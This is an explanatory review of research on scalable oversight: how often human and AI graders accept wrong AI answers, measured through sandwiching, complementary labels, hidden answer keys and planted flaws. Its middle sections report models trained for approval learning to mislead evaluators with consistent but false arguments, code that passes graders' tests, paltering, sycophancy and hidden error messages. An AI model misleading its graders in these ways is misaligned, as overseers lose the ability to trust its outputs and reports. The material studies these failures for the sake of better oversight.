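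*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the same paper, also reports on ten people who searched the web without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. With so few people, this is only a hint that seeing GPT-4's answer moved the scores of both strong and weak participants closer to GPT-4's own.

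On average, research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including its wrong ones. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers, so they had some ability to tell the difference. Confidence in wrong answers also rose in the second of two waves of participants, who earned an extra $15 for almost every question they answered correctly. Some participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One, who had struggled to understand a legal question, wrote of having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

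Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Someone who weighed the evidence correctly should on average become less confident in false answers as they learned more. But there were only twelve false answers, and GPT-4 may have given them on questions where the easily found sources are also misleading. If so, even an unbiased searcher might have become more confident in them. Comparing these results with how the ten people who searched alone did on the same twelve questions would help separate the two explanations.

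The researchers caution that the bias may be weaker with expert judges or better oversight methods, such as multi-turn debate. They also tested only two-option questions.

### Getting an error rate from the results

A team's accuracy equals the model's accuracy, plus the share of questions on which people corrected an error, minus the share on which they overturned a right answer. In the main experiment, GPT-4 got 36 of the 48 questions right. An average team score of 74% is about 35.5 right answers, half a question fewer than GPT-4. All the cases below produce that score.

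| Errors caught, of 12 | Right answers overturned, of 36 | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 100% | 1% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 75% | 10% |
| 6 | 6.5 | 50% | 18% |
| 12 | 12.5 | 0% | 35% |

We can therefore learn almost nothing about false acceptance from accuracy alone here. We can learn somewhat more when the team does much better than the model. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people with the model scored 18.2 points higher on MMLU than the model did when asked directly, so they must have corrected its answer on at least 18.2% of questions. The model was wrong on 42.8%, so they caught at least 43% of its errors and accepted at most 57%. The upper limit on acceptance for QuALITY is also 57%. These limits are approximate, because the model's scores come from the full question sets and the people's from samples of 100. The model may also have given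 participants different answers in conversation than it gave when asked directly.

The published figures for the preliminary experiment with GPT-3.5 allow a direct estimate of how often participants accepted wrong answers. Each of the 192 participants had one question on which the model's original answer was wrong, and Recchia and colleagues report that 72 of them answered it correctly. The other 120 did not, so the false acceptance rate was at most 62.5%. It could be lower because the 120 include anyone who ended up exactly undecided. Overall accuracy was 71%, or about 545 of 768 answers. Subtracting the 72 leaves about 473 correct answers to the 576 questions that the model got right, so participants overturned about 18% of its right answers.

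The participants caught fewer than half of the model's errors. A coin toss would have caught more, though it would also have overturned half of the model's right answers. The participants did adjust to the quality of what they heard. On average, talking to the model multiplied the odds they gave its original answer by about 4.5 when that answer was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong, so they became more confident in its wrong answers too.

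The 72 successes also overstate how well people detected errors. In 20 of these conversations, GPT-3.5 argued for the correct answer, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers first tested it. In four others, people seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant. Six people learned nothing useful from the conversation, one already knew the answer, and one broke the rules by using an outside source. The remaining 40 people, 21% of the 192, got to the right answer by drawing out contradictions or piecing together information from the model's replies.

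Changes in the model's answers are a problem for the estimate because a grader can falsely accept a wrong answer only if the model gives one. The main experiment avoids this by showing everyone the same prepared answer.

The paired arguments may have reduced false acceptance, even though they did not significantly improve overall accuracy. People who read them did better on the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

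GPT-3.5 was also not trained to get errors past these particular participants, and a model trained for its evaluators' approval is a harder test. Many participants caught errors by noticing contradictions, but a model that is consistently wrong, or that lies competently, would not contradict itself.

### Why a better model changes the overseer's behaviour

In many earlier experiments, researchers assigned the AI adviser an answer to defend, and half the time it was the wrong one. Someone who always accepted the adviser's answer would score only 50%, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. Recchia and colleagues instead let the model defend the answer it chose, which is called open consultancy. They knew of no published test with a frontier model in which human judges using an oversight method had done better than judges using open consultancy.

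Even an unbiased overseer should accept answers more readily when the model is usually right. Suppose a check finds a warning sign in 50% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones. If the model is right 75% of the time, an answer with a warning sign has a 53% chance of being wrong, so an overseer who wants to be right as often as possible should reject it. The false acceptance rate is then 50%. If the model improves to 80%, an answer with the same warning sign has only a 45% chance of being wrong, so the overseer should accept it. The false acceptance rate then rises to 100%, although the errors are no harder to spot.

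An error rate measured with a model that is wrong half the time may therefore underestimate the rate for a more accurate model. Developers can counter this by telling graders to reject anything with a warning sign, but graders will then also reject more good work. In the example, this would keep the false acceptance rate at 50% and the false rejection rate at 15%.

### When the model matches the experts

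Sandwiching also depends on experts who are clearly better than the model. Suppose that experts get 10% of two-option questions wrong and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If the model gets 25% wrong, it disagrees with the experts on 30% of questions, and the experts are wrong in a quarter of these disagreements. If the model also gets 10% wrong, the experts are wrong in half of the disagreements. If it gets 2% wrong, they are wrong in 84%. A study that treated the experts' answers as correct would record that an overseer had accepted an error each time the overseer rightly sided with the model in these cases.

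The GPT-4 version in the main experiment dates from June 2023, and newer models may match specialists on the same questions. Researchers can keep overseers at a disadvantage to the model by limiting their time, as in the QuALITY task, but lacking time is different from lacking the necessary concepts. Time limits also don't help researchers study questions that no expert can answer.

### Asking each specialist to rule out one answer

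Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, propose a way to use experts who cannot solve the whole problem. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can still rule out heart disease. Yin and colleagues call this a complementary label because it identifies an incorrect option rather than the correct one.

In their method, every question has a fixed set of options, each belonging to one specialist's field. For each question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the answer lies in that person's field. If the specialist says yes, the question has an ordinary label. If the specialist says no, the researchers know one wrong option and can check whether the model chose it.

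Suppose specialists have ruled out one wrong option in each of 300 four-option questions, and the model chose the ruled-out option in 30 of them. It avoided that option 90% of the time, but its accuracy is lower because it may have chosen one of the other wrong options. Each question has three wrong options, and the specialist was equally likely to rule out any of them, so about a third of the model's errors should be ruled-out options. The 30 known errors therefore suggest about 90 in total, or an accuracy of about 70%.

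For *K* options, if the model avoids the ruled-out option in a share *q* of cases, the estimate of its accuracy is:

(*K* − 1) × *q* − (*K* − 2)

In the example, that is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. The estimate is correct on average, but less precise than one from the same number of ordinary labels. With 300 complementary labels, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for ordinary ones. Matching the precision of ordinary labels takes 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many complementary labels, where *A* is the model's accuracy. That is about 3.9 times as many in the example, and 71 times as many with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%.

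Yin and colleagues tried the method on several sets of questions. On a set of medical abstracts, it estimated a model's accuracy at 68.8%, compared with 70.4% from ordinary labels. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, it gave 10.8% instead of 19.4%, with a standard deviation of about 16 points. Combining the two kinds of label gave steadier estimates. But they generated the specialists' verdicts from existing answer keys, so these tests show that the statistics work without showing that real specialists are reliable.

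The method assumes that each question has exactly one right option, that fields do not overlap and that specialists make no mistakes in their own field. If specialists in the example wrongly ruled out the correct answer in just six of the 300 cases, and the model had chosen it each time, the estimate would fall from 70% to 64%. Some open-ended problems can fit the format. When a large piece of software fails, for instance, the engineers responsible for each part could say whether the fault is in theirs. A research plan whose flaw lies in how its parts fit together seems harder to divide up.

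This estimate measures the model's accuracy, but researchers could extend it to measure a grader's error rate by applying it separately to the answers the grader accepts and rejects. Suppose the grader accepted 240 of the 300 answers, and specialists ruled out 18 of the accepted answers and 12 of the 60 rejected ones. Multiplying by three gives an estimated 54 wrong answers among those accepted and 36 among those rejected. The grader would then have accepted 54 of the 90 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of 60%. This figure would be rough because so few answers were ruled out, but no specialist would have had to solve a whole problem.

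Yin and colleagues also used complementary labels as a score for improving AI systems automatically. With four options, a single specialist's verdict passes two-thirds of wrong answers, which makes it a poor way to grade answers. But right answers always pass if the specialists make no mistakes, so a model gains from a wrong answer only when it doesn't know the right one. In that case, guessing scores better than admitting it doesn't know, because a guess has at least a two-thirds chance of passing.

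## Hidden answer keys and evaluators of a model trained for approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how evaluators' error rates change when a model is trained to win their approval. The models in the sandwiching experiments had no such training. The method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the grader is usually a reward model trained on people's verdicts. The models had about seven billion parameters and are now long out of date, so the experiment matters today mainly for its design.

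### Two tasks with known answers

Researchers can use a hidden answer key to count an evaluator's errors. The method works only on questions with known answers, and the key can be wrong.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages that Bowman and colleagues also used. Wen and colleagues reduced each question to two options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model chose an option and argued for it. The answer key came from three to five people who had answered each question with no time limit. In the second task, the model wrote Python programs for problems from a collection called APPS. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

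The researchers hired 35 native English speakers through a freelancing site, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge answers about the passages. They could read the passage but had only three minutes for each answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers had screened both groups in a trial round, removing careless people and those who simply agreed with the model, so unscreened raters might do worse.

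Evaluators stated their confidence that the output was correct, in steps of 25 points, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They earned more for correct verdicts. The pay for judging programs also discouraged them from answering "unsure", so their stated confidence is not a reliable probability.

### Training for approval

The researchers trained the passage model in two separate runs, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments about these passages. The other, more general one had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two chatbots' replies.

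The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they imitated the evaluators with a simple rule. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The training reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. This rule's verdicts correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators. The full set of tests correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at only 0.49.

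The people in the main experiment took no part in this training. They judged outputs from the starting model and the trained model without knowing which was which, and nobody saw the same question twice.

| | Passages, task-specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | little change | about 52% → 50% | about 35%, little change |
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
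| Overall error rate of evaluators | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The approximate correctness levels come from *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), a critique based on the experiment's code. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that uses the experiment as an example, gives the change under the general reward as −1.8 points.

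After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. Before training, they had not done much better than chance, probably because three minutes is far too short to read the passage.

Each comparison used 250 questions. Both versions of the model were right on about 100 of them, both were wrong on about 100, and only one was right on the other 50. Wen and colleagues weighted the results to match the natural mix of questions when they calculated correctness, approval and overall error. They calculated the false acceptance rate only on the questions that both versions got wrong. If each rate rests on about 100 independent verdicts, the 95% margin of error on each increase is roughly 13 points either way, so the increase for programs could be from about 5 to 32 points.

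The researchers also checked whether a few easily misled evaluators accounted for the result. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the passage evaluators under the two rewards, and for nine of the ten programmers. The average increase was statistically significant in all three cases, but only barely for the programmers (p = 0.049).

### Why both versions had to be wrong

Training can raise the false acceptance rate without making any answer more convincing. Suppose a model makes 50 obvious errors, of which evaluators accept 10%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they accept 70%. The false acceptance rate is 40%. If training removes the obvious errors but not the subtle ones, the rate rises to 70%, even though evaluators accept fewer wrong answers in total (35 instead of 40). Comparing the model before and after training on questions it gets wrong both times largely avoids this problem.

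The comparison is especially clean for the passages because each question has only two options. If both models are wrong, they gave the same answer, and only their arguments can differ. Two wrong programs can fail in different ways, and one may be much closer to working. In one pair, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the hidden tests and the starting model's passed none. In another, the trained model's program passed 26.8% and the starting model's passed 58.3%. Evaluators wrongly approved the trained model's program both times, so a program could win approval without being closer to correct.

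### What made wrong answers convincing

The starting model often undermined its own wrong answers. It would argue for one option and end up defending the other, or invent evidence irrelevant to the question. The trained model kept to one line of argument, and its invented or selectively quoted evidence was more relevant. Its reasoning still contained errors, but they were harder to notice. Evaluators also accepted more of its wrong answers with complete confidence.

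The trained model's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas the starting model's usually failed the first one. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who could not follow the code relied on their tests, the kind of check that the training reward imitated. The trained model also wrote fewer of the lines evaluators looked at first, such as those likely to crash on unusual inputs.

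Lack of effort does not explain the errors. Evaluators used the full three minutes on passages from both versions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on the answer key and had people judge answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, and the false acceptance rate rose much less than it had under the imperfect rewards. This makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning alone caused the larger rise. Training in this run did not reward the passage model for arguing well, and its explanations left many evaluators unsure.

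### A moving error rate

The evaluators, the questions and the time limits stayed the same, but the false acceptance rate rose by 18 to 24 points. A rate measured on a model's outputs before training can therefore understate the rate during training.

It can also spoil a correction based on the old rate. Suppose evaluators pass 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the model is right half the time. They approve 55% of its answers. Training then raises the false acceptance rate from 30% to 48% and leaves the model's accuracy unchanged, so approval rises to 64%. With the old rates, the correction given earlier estimates the model's accuracy at (0.64 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30), or 68%, although it is still 50%.

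New evaluators would not have exposed the problem here. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends held-out human judgements as one of several checks on a model trained against a reward model. The evaluators in this experiment provided such judgements, but they approved more of the trained model's answers, and only the answer key showed that the improvement was false.

The researchers also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, but it was little better than chance at detecting wrong outputs from the models trained for approval. A similar probe had been almost perfect at detecting bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it.

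### Training on what the evaluator believes

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain mathematically how this can happen. In their theory, the evaluator sees only part of what a model does, forms a belief about the rest, and rates the model according to that belief. Training then favours whatever the evaluator believes is good.

One of their examples is an AI assistant that installs software. The user sees only a log, and the assistant can keep error messages out of it. When the log doesn't mention a package, the user has to guess whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failed installation. A user who thinks hiding is unlikely will prefer a log that omits the package to one with an error message, so training will teach the assistant to hide its errors. If the user is suspicious enough, the assistant has no incentive to hide them. In a small simulation, the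 assistant stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

The theory defines two kinds of error. Overestimation error is the amount by which an output's believed value exceeds its true value, or zero if it does not. Underestimation error is the same thing in the other direction. Averaged over everything the model does, these give:

believed value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

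One policy, or way for the model to behave, has the highest true value, and one has the highest believed value. If no policy has both, the second looks better to the evaluator but is worse. For example, the first might be worth 10 and look worth 9, while the second is worth 7 and looks worth 11. Overestimation minus underestimation is then −1 for the first and +4 for the second. Moving from the first to the second therefore requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

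Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, in which a policy increases both the evaluator's overestimation and the evaluator's estimate of the policy's value. In the second case, overjustification, the policy reduces underestimation at the expense of the real task. Emmons, a coauthor, illustrated both with examples from his childhood in an interview with Daniel Filan (2024), *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. Sweeping dirt under the furniture would be deceptive inflation, and carrying the broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents could see him working would be overjustification.

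Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. Emmons said his team wanted a definition that covered behaviour learned by trial and error, whether or not the model has any idea what the evaluator thinks. The experiment with passages and programs likewise shows that training can produce more convincing errors, but it does not show that the models reasoned about their graders.

When every output is simply right or wrong, approval equals correctness plus false acceptances minus false rejections, each measured as a share of all outputs. Under the general reward, approval rose 9.4 points and correctness fell 1.8, so the gap between them widened by 11.2 points. The evaluators' two kinds of error together rose by 7.4 points. False acceptances must therefore have risen by 9.3 points and false rejections fallen by 1.9.

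For programs, if correctness did not change, almost all of the 14.4-point increase was false acceptance. Under the task-specific reward, the same assumption gives about 11 more points of false acceptance and 5 more of false rejection. The rise in false rejection is odd after training for approval, because false rejection lowers approval. But the reward model only imitated human judges, and the real evaluators may have disliked something it rewarded.

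The theorem compares the best possible policies, with unlimited feedback, and uses the truly best policy as its reference, while the experiment used the model before training. The equation holds for any two policies, but the theorem does not predict how far a real training run will go.

If developers knew exactly what evaluators believed, they could account for those beliefs in training. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary training had failed, and the modified training found the best policy in three. They attributed one of these successes to luck, because the feedback in that case did not contain enough information to identify the best policy.

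### Missing text in the training runs

Chandna and colleagues wanted to build on the experiment with the passages but found serious problems in its code. The reward models saw the question, the options and the model's argument but never the passage, so they could not check the argument against the text. The model in training received fewer than 500 tokens of each passage, out of an average of about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that more than 86% of these shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the experiment, each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

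In the earlier formula, honest work would have little chance of success. A model that cannot work out the answer can still learn to make a guess sound convincing, and a reward model without access to the passage cannot penalise it for inventing quotations.

The critics then re-ran the training with the general reward, but supplied the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They concluded that the original effect sizes were probably much too large, though they still considered the underlying risk plausible.

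According to the critics, the original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't check everything either. That is true of many evaluators, but the paper did not mention the shortened passages or the missing text, and it described its training as standard.

The missing text cannot fully explain the original decline in accuracy, although the critics say at one point that it does. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They also had no human evaluators, and a model could be learning to persuade people whether its accuracy stays at chance or improves. Even if the false acceptance rate in the successful re-run had risen from 47% to 70%, as in the original, wrong answers that people accepted would have fallen from about 24% to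 20% of all outputs, because the model gave fewer wrong answers.

For programs, the critics found that the training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens. The limit may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. The critics did not re-run this part with corrections, so the result for programs is doubtful but has not been overturned.

These faults affect the human verdicts less. Evaluators had the full passage, and they still accepted more of the trained model's wrong answers. The experiment is therefore still good evidence that a grader's error rate depends on how the model was trained, but weak evidence about how much the rate would rise in a competent training run, where the model can often earn its reward by answering correctly.

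### Evidence from other studies

Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already found a related effect in 2023, with a reward model as the grader. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that they used a stronger reward model as the reference standard. When they optimised a model against a weaker reward model, its score from the stronger one eventually fell. The same happened when they left the model unchanged and picked whichever of several outputs the weaker grader scored highest, so selection alone can favour outputs that the grader has overrated. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a review of automated grading, reports that using several reward models together reduces the problem but does not remove it.

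*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after RLHF on tests that included a simulated marketplace. After training, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48% over the starting model. All four kinds of misleading language it tracked also became more common, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). These results are consistent with the experiment with passages and programs, but they do not provide a false acceptance rate because the ratings measured satisfaction rather than correctness.

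Theoretical work has also begun to examine when training on approval goes wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions under which preference data biases the reward towards agreeing with users and so changes a model's behaviour. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns that a better score on an imperfect reward can accompany better, unchanged or worse performance on the real goal. Both the failed training run and the corrected one fit that description.

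None of this work repeats the central measurement, in which people judge a modern model's answers before and after training for approval, and their judgments are checked against a hidden key. We therefore don't know whether the effect holds for current models, or how large it would be. We also don't know either of these things for evaluators with more skill or time, because Wen and colleagues did not vary them. They acknowledge that more capable people might give different results. More time would probably have reduced errors on the passages, since untimed readers supplied the answer key, but it might have reduced them equally for both versions of the model.

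A repeat of the study would not have to be very large. Researchers would need about 115 wrong outputs from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false acceptance from 30% to 48%. If the model were right 80% of the time, they would need about 575 outputs from each version to get that many wrong ones.

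## Planted flaws in papers, code and scores

An investigator can plant an error in a sound research paper to make up for the lack of an answer key. Medical journals have audited their peer reviewers this way since the 1990s. In the 1970s, software engineers began "seeding" programs with known bugs to estimate how many unknown ones remained.

### The procedure

The investigator starts with work believed to be sound and changes one thing, such as a number, a formula or a comparison. A specialist confirms that the change is a real error and that it matters. Graders receive the flawed items mixed with untouched ones, without knowing which are which. The catch rate is the share of planted flaws they report, and the false alarm rate is the share of untouched items they object to. If graders reject a flawed item exactly when they catch its flaw, their false acceptance rate on the flawed items is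 one minus the catch rate.

The untouched items are controls. Without them, a grader who objected to everything would get a perfect score.

### Experts checking an AI's scores

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured both rates in *EduPanel*. EduPanel is an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing, and explains each score. Twelve people with university degrees and teaching experience first scored 12 videos themselves. They then saw the AI's scores and explanations, and rated how far they agreed with each one from 1 to 5. The researchers had raised or lowered some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the participants that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them that errors had been planted.

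The researchers planted 34 false scores and later discarded eight as unsuitable. The experts caught 44% of the remaining 26, counting an agreement rating of 1 or 2 as a catch. They raised false alarms on 10% of the AI's scores that were within a point of the reference. The catch rate rose with the size of the error, from 29% for scores two points off to 41% for three points and 55% for four.

The reference was one researcher's judgement, which drew on the experts' ratings and the AI's comments. When Dong and colleagues used the experts' own blind ratings as the reference instead, the experts distinguished planted scores from correct ones about as well as before.

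The usefulness of such checkers would depend on how common errors are. If 5% of an AI judge's scores were this far off, 1,000 scores would include 50 bad ones. Experts with these rates would object to 22 of the bad scores and 95 of the good ones, so fewer than one in five objections would be right.

The experts seldom changed their own scores after seeing a planted one. Dong and colleagues interpret this as a gap between noticing an error and acting on it. But the experts had already scored the videos, and an expert who thought the AI was wrong had no reason to change their own score.

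### Flaws that leave little trace

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI reviewers. GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning caught the most errors, 71, and a commercial tool called Reviewer3 caught the fewest, 30. Together, the 11 reviewers caught 93.

The seven errors that none of them caught were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the details of the study's advance registration and the statement that it reported all measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader cannot rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the one that worked. Reviewers notice an omission only if they know what the paper should contain, whereas they may catch a false sentence because it contradicts something else in the paper.

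If the errors had all been equally hard to find and the systems had missed them independently, the 11 systems together would have missed almost none. Some of the systems were versions of the same model, which explains part of the overlap in what they missed, but the errors probably also differed greatly in difficulty, which a single catch rate doesn't show.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. In its best run, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked whether its comments about anything other than the planted errors were right. Without extra reasoning, it made 704 comments and caught 66 errors.

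*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2026) also planted flaws that left every number intact, by misstating a rule, criterion or formula in each of 60 correct solutions to engineering problems. Its automatic checks, which compare numbers and redo the arithmetic, caught none of them. Each of the four AI judges labelled at most about a third of the altered steps as errors, even though they had a correct solution for comparison. The judges also saw each step in its original form, and a flaw counted as caught only if the judge flagged the altered version but not the original. Counting a vaguer label, meant for irrelevant or nonsensical steps, raised the highest count to 33 of 60.

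The final answers to these problems were still right, but the defects matter to someone who relies on the reasoning, for example by applying the misstated rule to another problem.

In *Tampered ML* (2026), Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues tested whether AI models could recognise flaws in the design of machine-learning experiments. They used language models to extract an experiment from a published paper, write it up as a proposal and produce a second version with one flaw. The flawed version might give one method more tuning than its rival, or use a measure that doesn't fit the claim. A typical proposal was about 1,050 words long, and a typical edit changed 2% of the text.

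The benchmark has 1,858 of these pairs. Models had to pick the sounder design and saw each pair twice, in opposite orders. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was right both times on 77.9% of pairs, where guessing would score 25%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 picked correctly about 66% of the time, but was right in both orders on only 43% of pairs.

Graders usually see only one version of a piece of work, which makes flaws harder to find. Ebadian and colleagues therefore also had models score each proposal by itself, from 0 to 100. On a sample of 1,000 pairs, Opus 5 scored the original above the flawed version 68.8% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. Every model did worse than when it compared the two versions directly.

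Even this result is not a catch rate, because a model might give the original 85 and the flawed version 82, and a developer who accepted everything above 70 would then accept both.

### Finding the flaw or rejecting the work

A grader can also reject flawed work for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that research on oversight has mostly recorded whether judges reach the right verdict, and much less often whether they find the actual problem. A judge who rejects a bad proof because it looks untidy may accept another bad proof that looks neat.

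FindTheFlaws contains five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the artificial language Lojban. Each has questions with long solutions that experts have either confirmed as correct or annotated with the specific error. The researchers selected examples adversarially for some datasets and, for others, asked models to introduce flaws, which human experts reviewed and sometimes rewrote. Because the errors are marked, an experimenter can credit only the objections that identify the right problem. Experts did better than the best models tested on some tasks, so their annotations could serve as a reference standard for those models.

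Ebadian and colleagues examined cases in which models had preferred the flawed design. The models often mentioned the relevant problem but dismissed it as standard practice, or took extra detail as a sign of rigour. In one pair, the flawed design left certain failures out of a win rate. A model called this omission a red flag when it read the original design first, but praised it when it read the flawed design first.

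Two of three leading models judged pairs of designs better when told that one of the designs contained a flaw, and better still when told what kind of flaw it was. The comparison used 896 pairs that at least one of the three models had failed to judge correctly in both orders. If graders are told to expect planted errors, a test may therefore overstate how many they would catch in ordinary work.

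### Whether the planted flaws are real

A planted flaw serves as a reference standard and, like any reference standard, it can be wrong. Ebadian and colleagues had people with graduate-level training in machine learning review 210 pairs of experiment designs, with one reviewer per pair. The reviewers first chose the sounder design, then learned which was the original and what the intended flaw was. They judged 166 of the pairs valid. In most of the rest, they agreed that the edit changed the experiment but did not think it made it clearly worse.

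The sample overrepresented difficult pairs, so the researchers weighted it to match the whole benchmark. They estimated that 86% of pairs are valid (95% confidence interval 81% to 91%).

Doubtful pairs were most common where the models did worst. Reviewers judged only 52 of 79 pairs (66%) valid when all three leading models had failed, compared with 82 of 88 (93%) when at least two had succeeded. The benchmark contains 290 pairs that all three models failed. If 66% of those are valid, about 99 have no clear flaw, which would explain part of the models' low scores.

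This is a general problem with making planted flaws harder to find, because discarding every flaw that graders catch leaves both the subtle flaws and any supposed flaws that are not errors. Litvak's first set of errors was so easy that the models caught almost all of them, and several rounds of revision made them harder. Litvak spot-checked the final set but did not check all 100 by hand.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

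Reviewers of a seeded paper may also report natural flaws, meaning errors that were there before anyone planted anything. Suppose an investigator plants *S* flaws, and reviewers find *s* of them along with *n* natural ones. If they find natural flaws at the same rate as planted ones, *n* is a fraction *s*/*S* of all the natural flaws. The estimated natural total is then:

*nS*/*s*

If reviewers find 40 of 100 planted flaws and 12 natural ones, the estimate is 12 × 100/40 = 30 natural flaws, of which they missed 18. These counts are small, so the estimate has a standard error of about 8. Any total from about 18 to 50 is reasonably consistent with the counts.

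Someone also has to confirm that the 12 are real. If reviewers reported 20 problems and only 12 were genuine, counting all 20 would give an estimate of 50. Checking takes a lot of work with AI reviewers. If GPT-5.5 used one comment for each planted error it caught in Litvak's test, it made 441 other comments. The estimate would be about 620 natural flaws in the ten papers if each of those comments described a different real flaw, but about 62 if only a tenth did.

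Litvak suggests doing a similar calculation separately for each kind of error. If reviewers catch only 10% of the planted errors of one kind, the estimated number of natural errors of that kind is ten times the number they report. This avoids applying one catch rate to both easy and hard errors. Litvak notes that the method fails for any kind of error that no reviewer catches, because it would require dividing by a catch rate of zero.

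If reviewers catch every planted flaw, the formula implies that they have missed no natural ones either, which is too confident. Let *p* be their true miss rate, and let *n* now stand for the number of trials. If the trials are independent, the chance of no misses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A perfect record therefore still allows a true miss rate of up to about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence.

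Gull and colleagues report such a record. Their benchmark uses templates, which are short programs that generate many versions of an engineering problem along with worked solutions. For each of five branches of engineering, three experts reviewed 30 templates mixed with four that contained a planted error, such as a wrong constant or sign. They knew some templates contained planted errors but not which ones. Every expert rejected all four, for a total of 60 correct verdicts out of 60, so the rule gives an upper limit of 5% on their miss rate.

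That limit assumes 60 independent trials, but there were only 20 different flaws. If experts in the same branch tend to miss the same flaws, the number of independent trials is closer to 20, and the limit is closer to 15%.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

The same experts agreed much less about the templates without planted errors. In the first round, 22 of the 150 were rejected by at least one expert, but in seven of those cases the other two approved. Each time, either two experts missed a real defect or one objected to something that was not a defect. Their perfect record on planted errors is therefore weak evidence of how reliably they find natural ones.

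Venkat and Anjali (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*. Their company makes a system that answers questions about databases. An AI model, here GPT-5.1, turns each question into a query in the database language SQL and writes up the result. The system then gives the answer a confidence score based on automatic checks, an AI judge's comments and the agreement between five separate attempts, and withholds answers with low scores.

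Venkat and Anjali planted eight kinds of error in answers labelled as correct, with 60 examples of each. When an error changed the query, they ran the faulty query and had the model write a new answer from the result, so the text matched the data. Four kinds, such as naming a table that doesn't exist, had an exact automatic check, and the system withheld all 240 of those answers. Detecting the other four kinds depended on the AI judge.

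| Planted error | Withheld after planting | Withheld before planting | Intended check fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong time window | 90.0% | 41.7% | 83.3% |
| Wrong aggregate, such as a sum for an average | 75.0% | 38.3% | 96.7% |
| Reversed intent | 75.0% | 33.3% | 63.3% |
| Partial answer | 70.0% | 33.3% | 55.0% |

The system withheld 70% to 90% of the answers with these planted errors, but only 43.7% of the 410 wrong answers that GPT-5.1 had produced on its own. The last column shows that it did not always withhold an answer for the intended reason. It withheld 70% of partial answers, although the check for them fired on only 55%. The check for wrong aggregates fired on 58 of 60, but 11 of those answers still passed.

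The two sets of errors differ in more than their origin. The planted errors were drawn equally from kinds that the system was designed to catch, while the natural ones were whatever mistakes the model made. The planted errors were also made by altering correct answers, so they probably came from easier questions. If the system compared an altered answer with four unaltered attempts, the disagreement would have made the error stand out, but a model that misreads a question on its own may do so in all five attempts.

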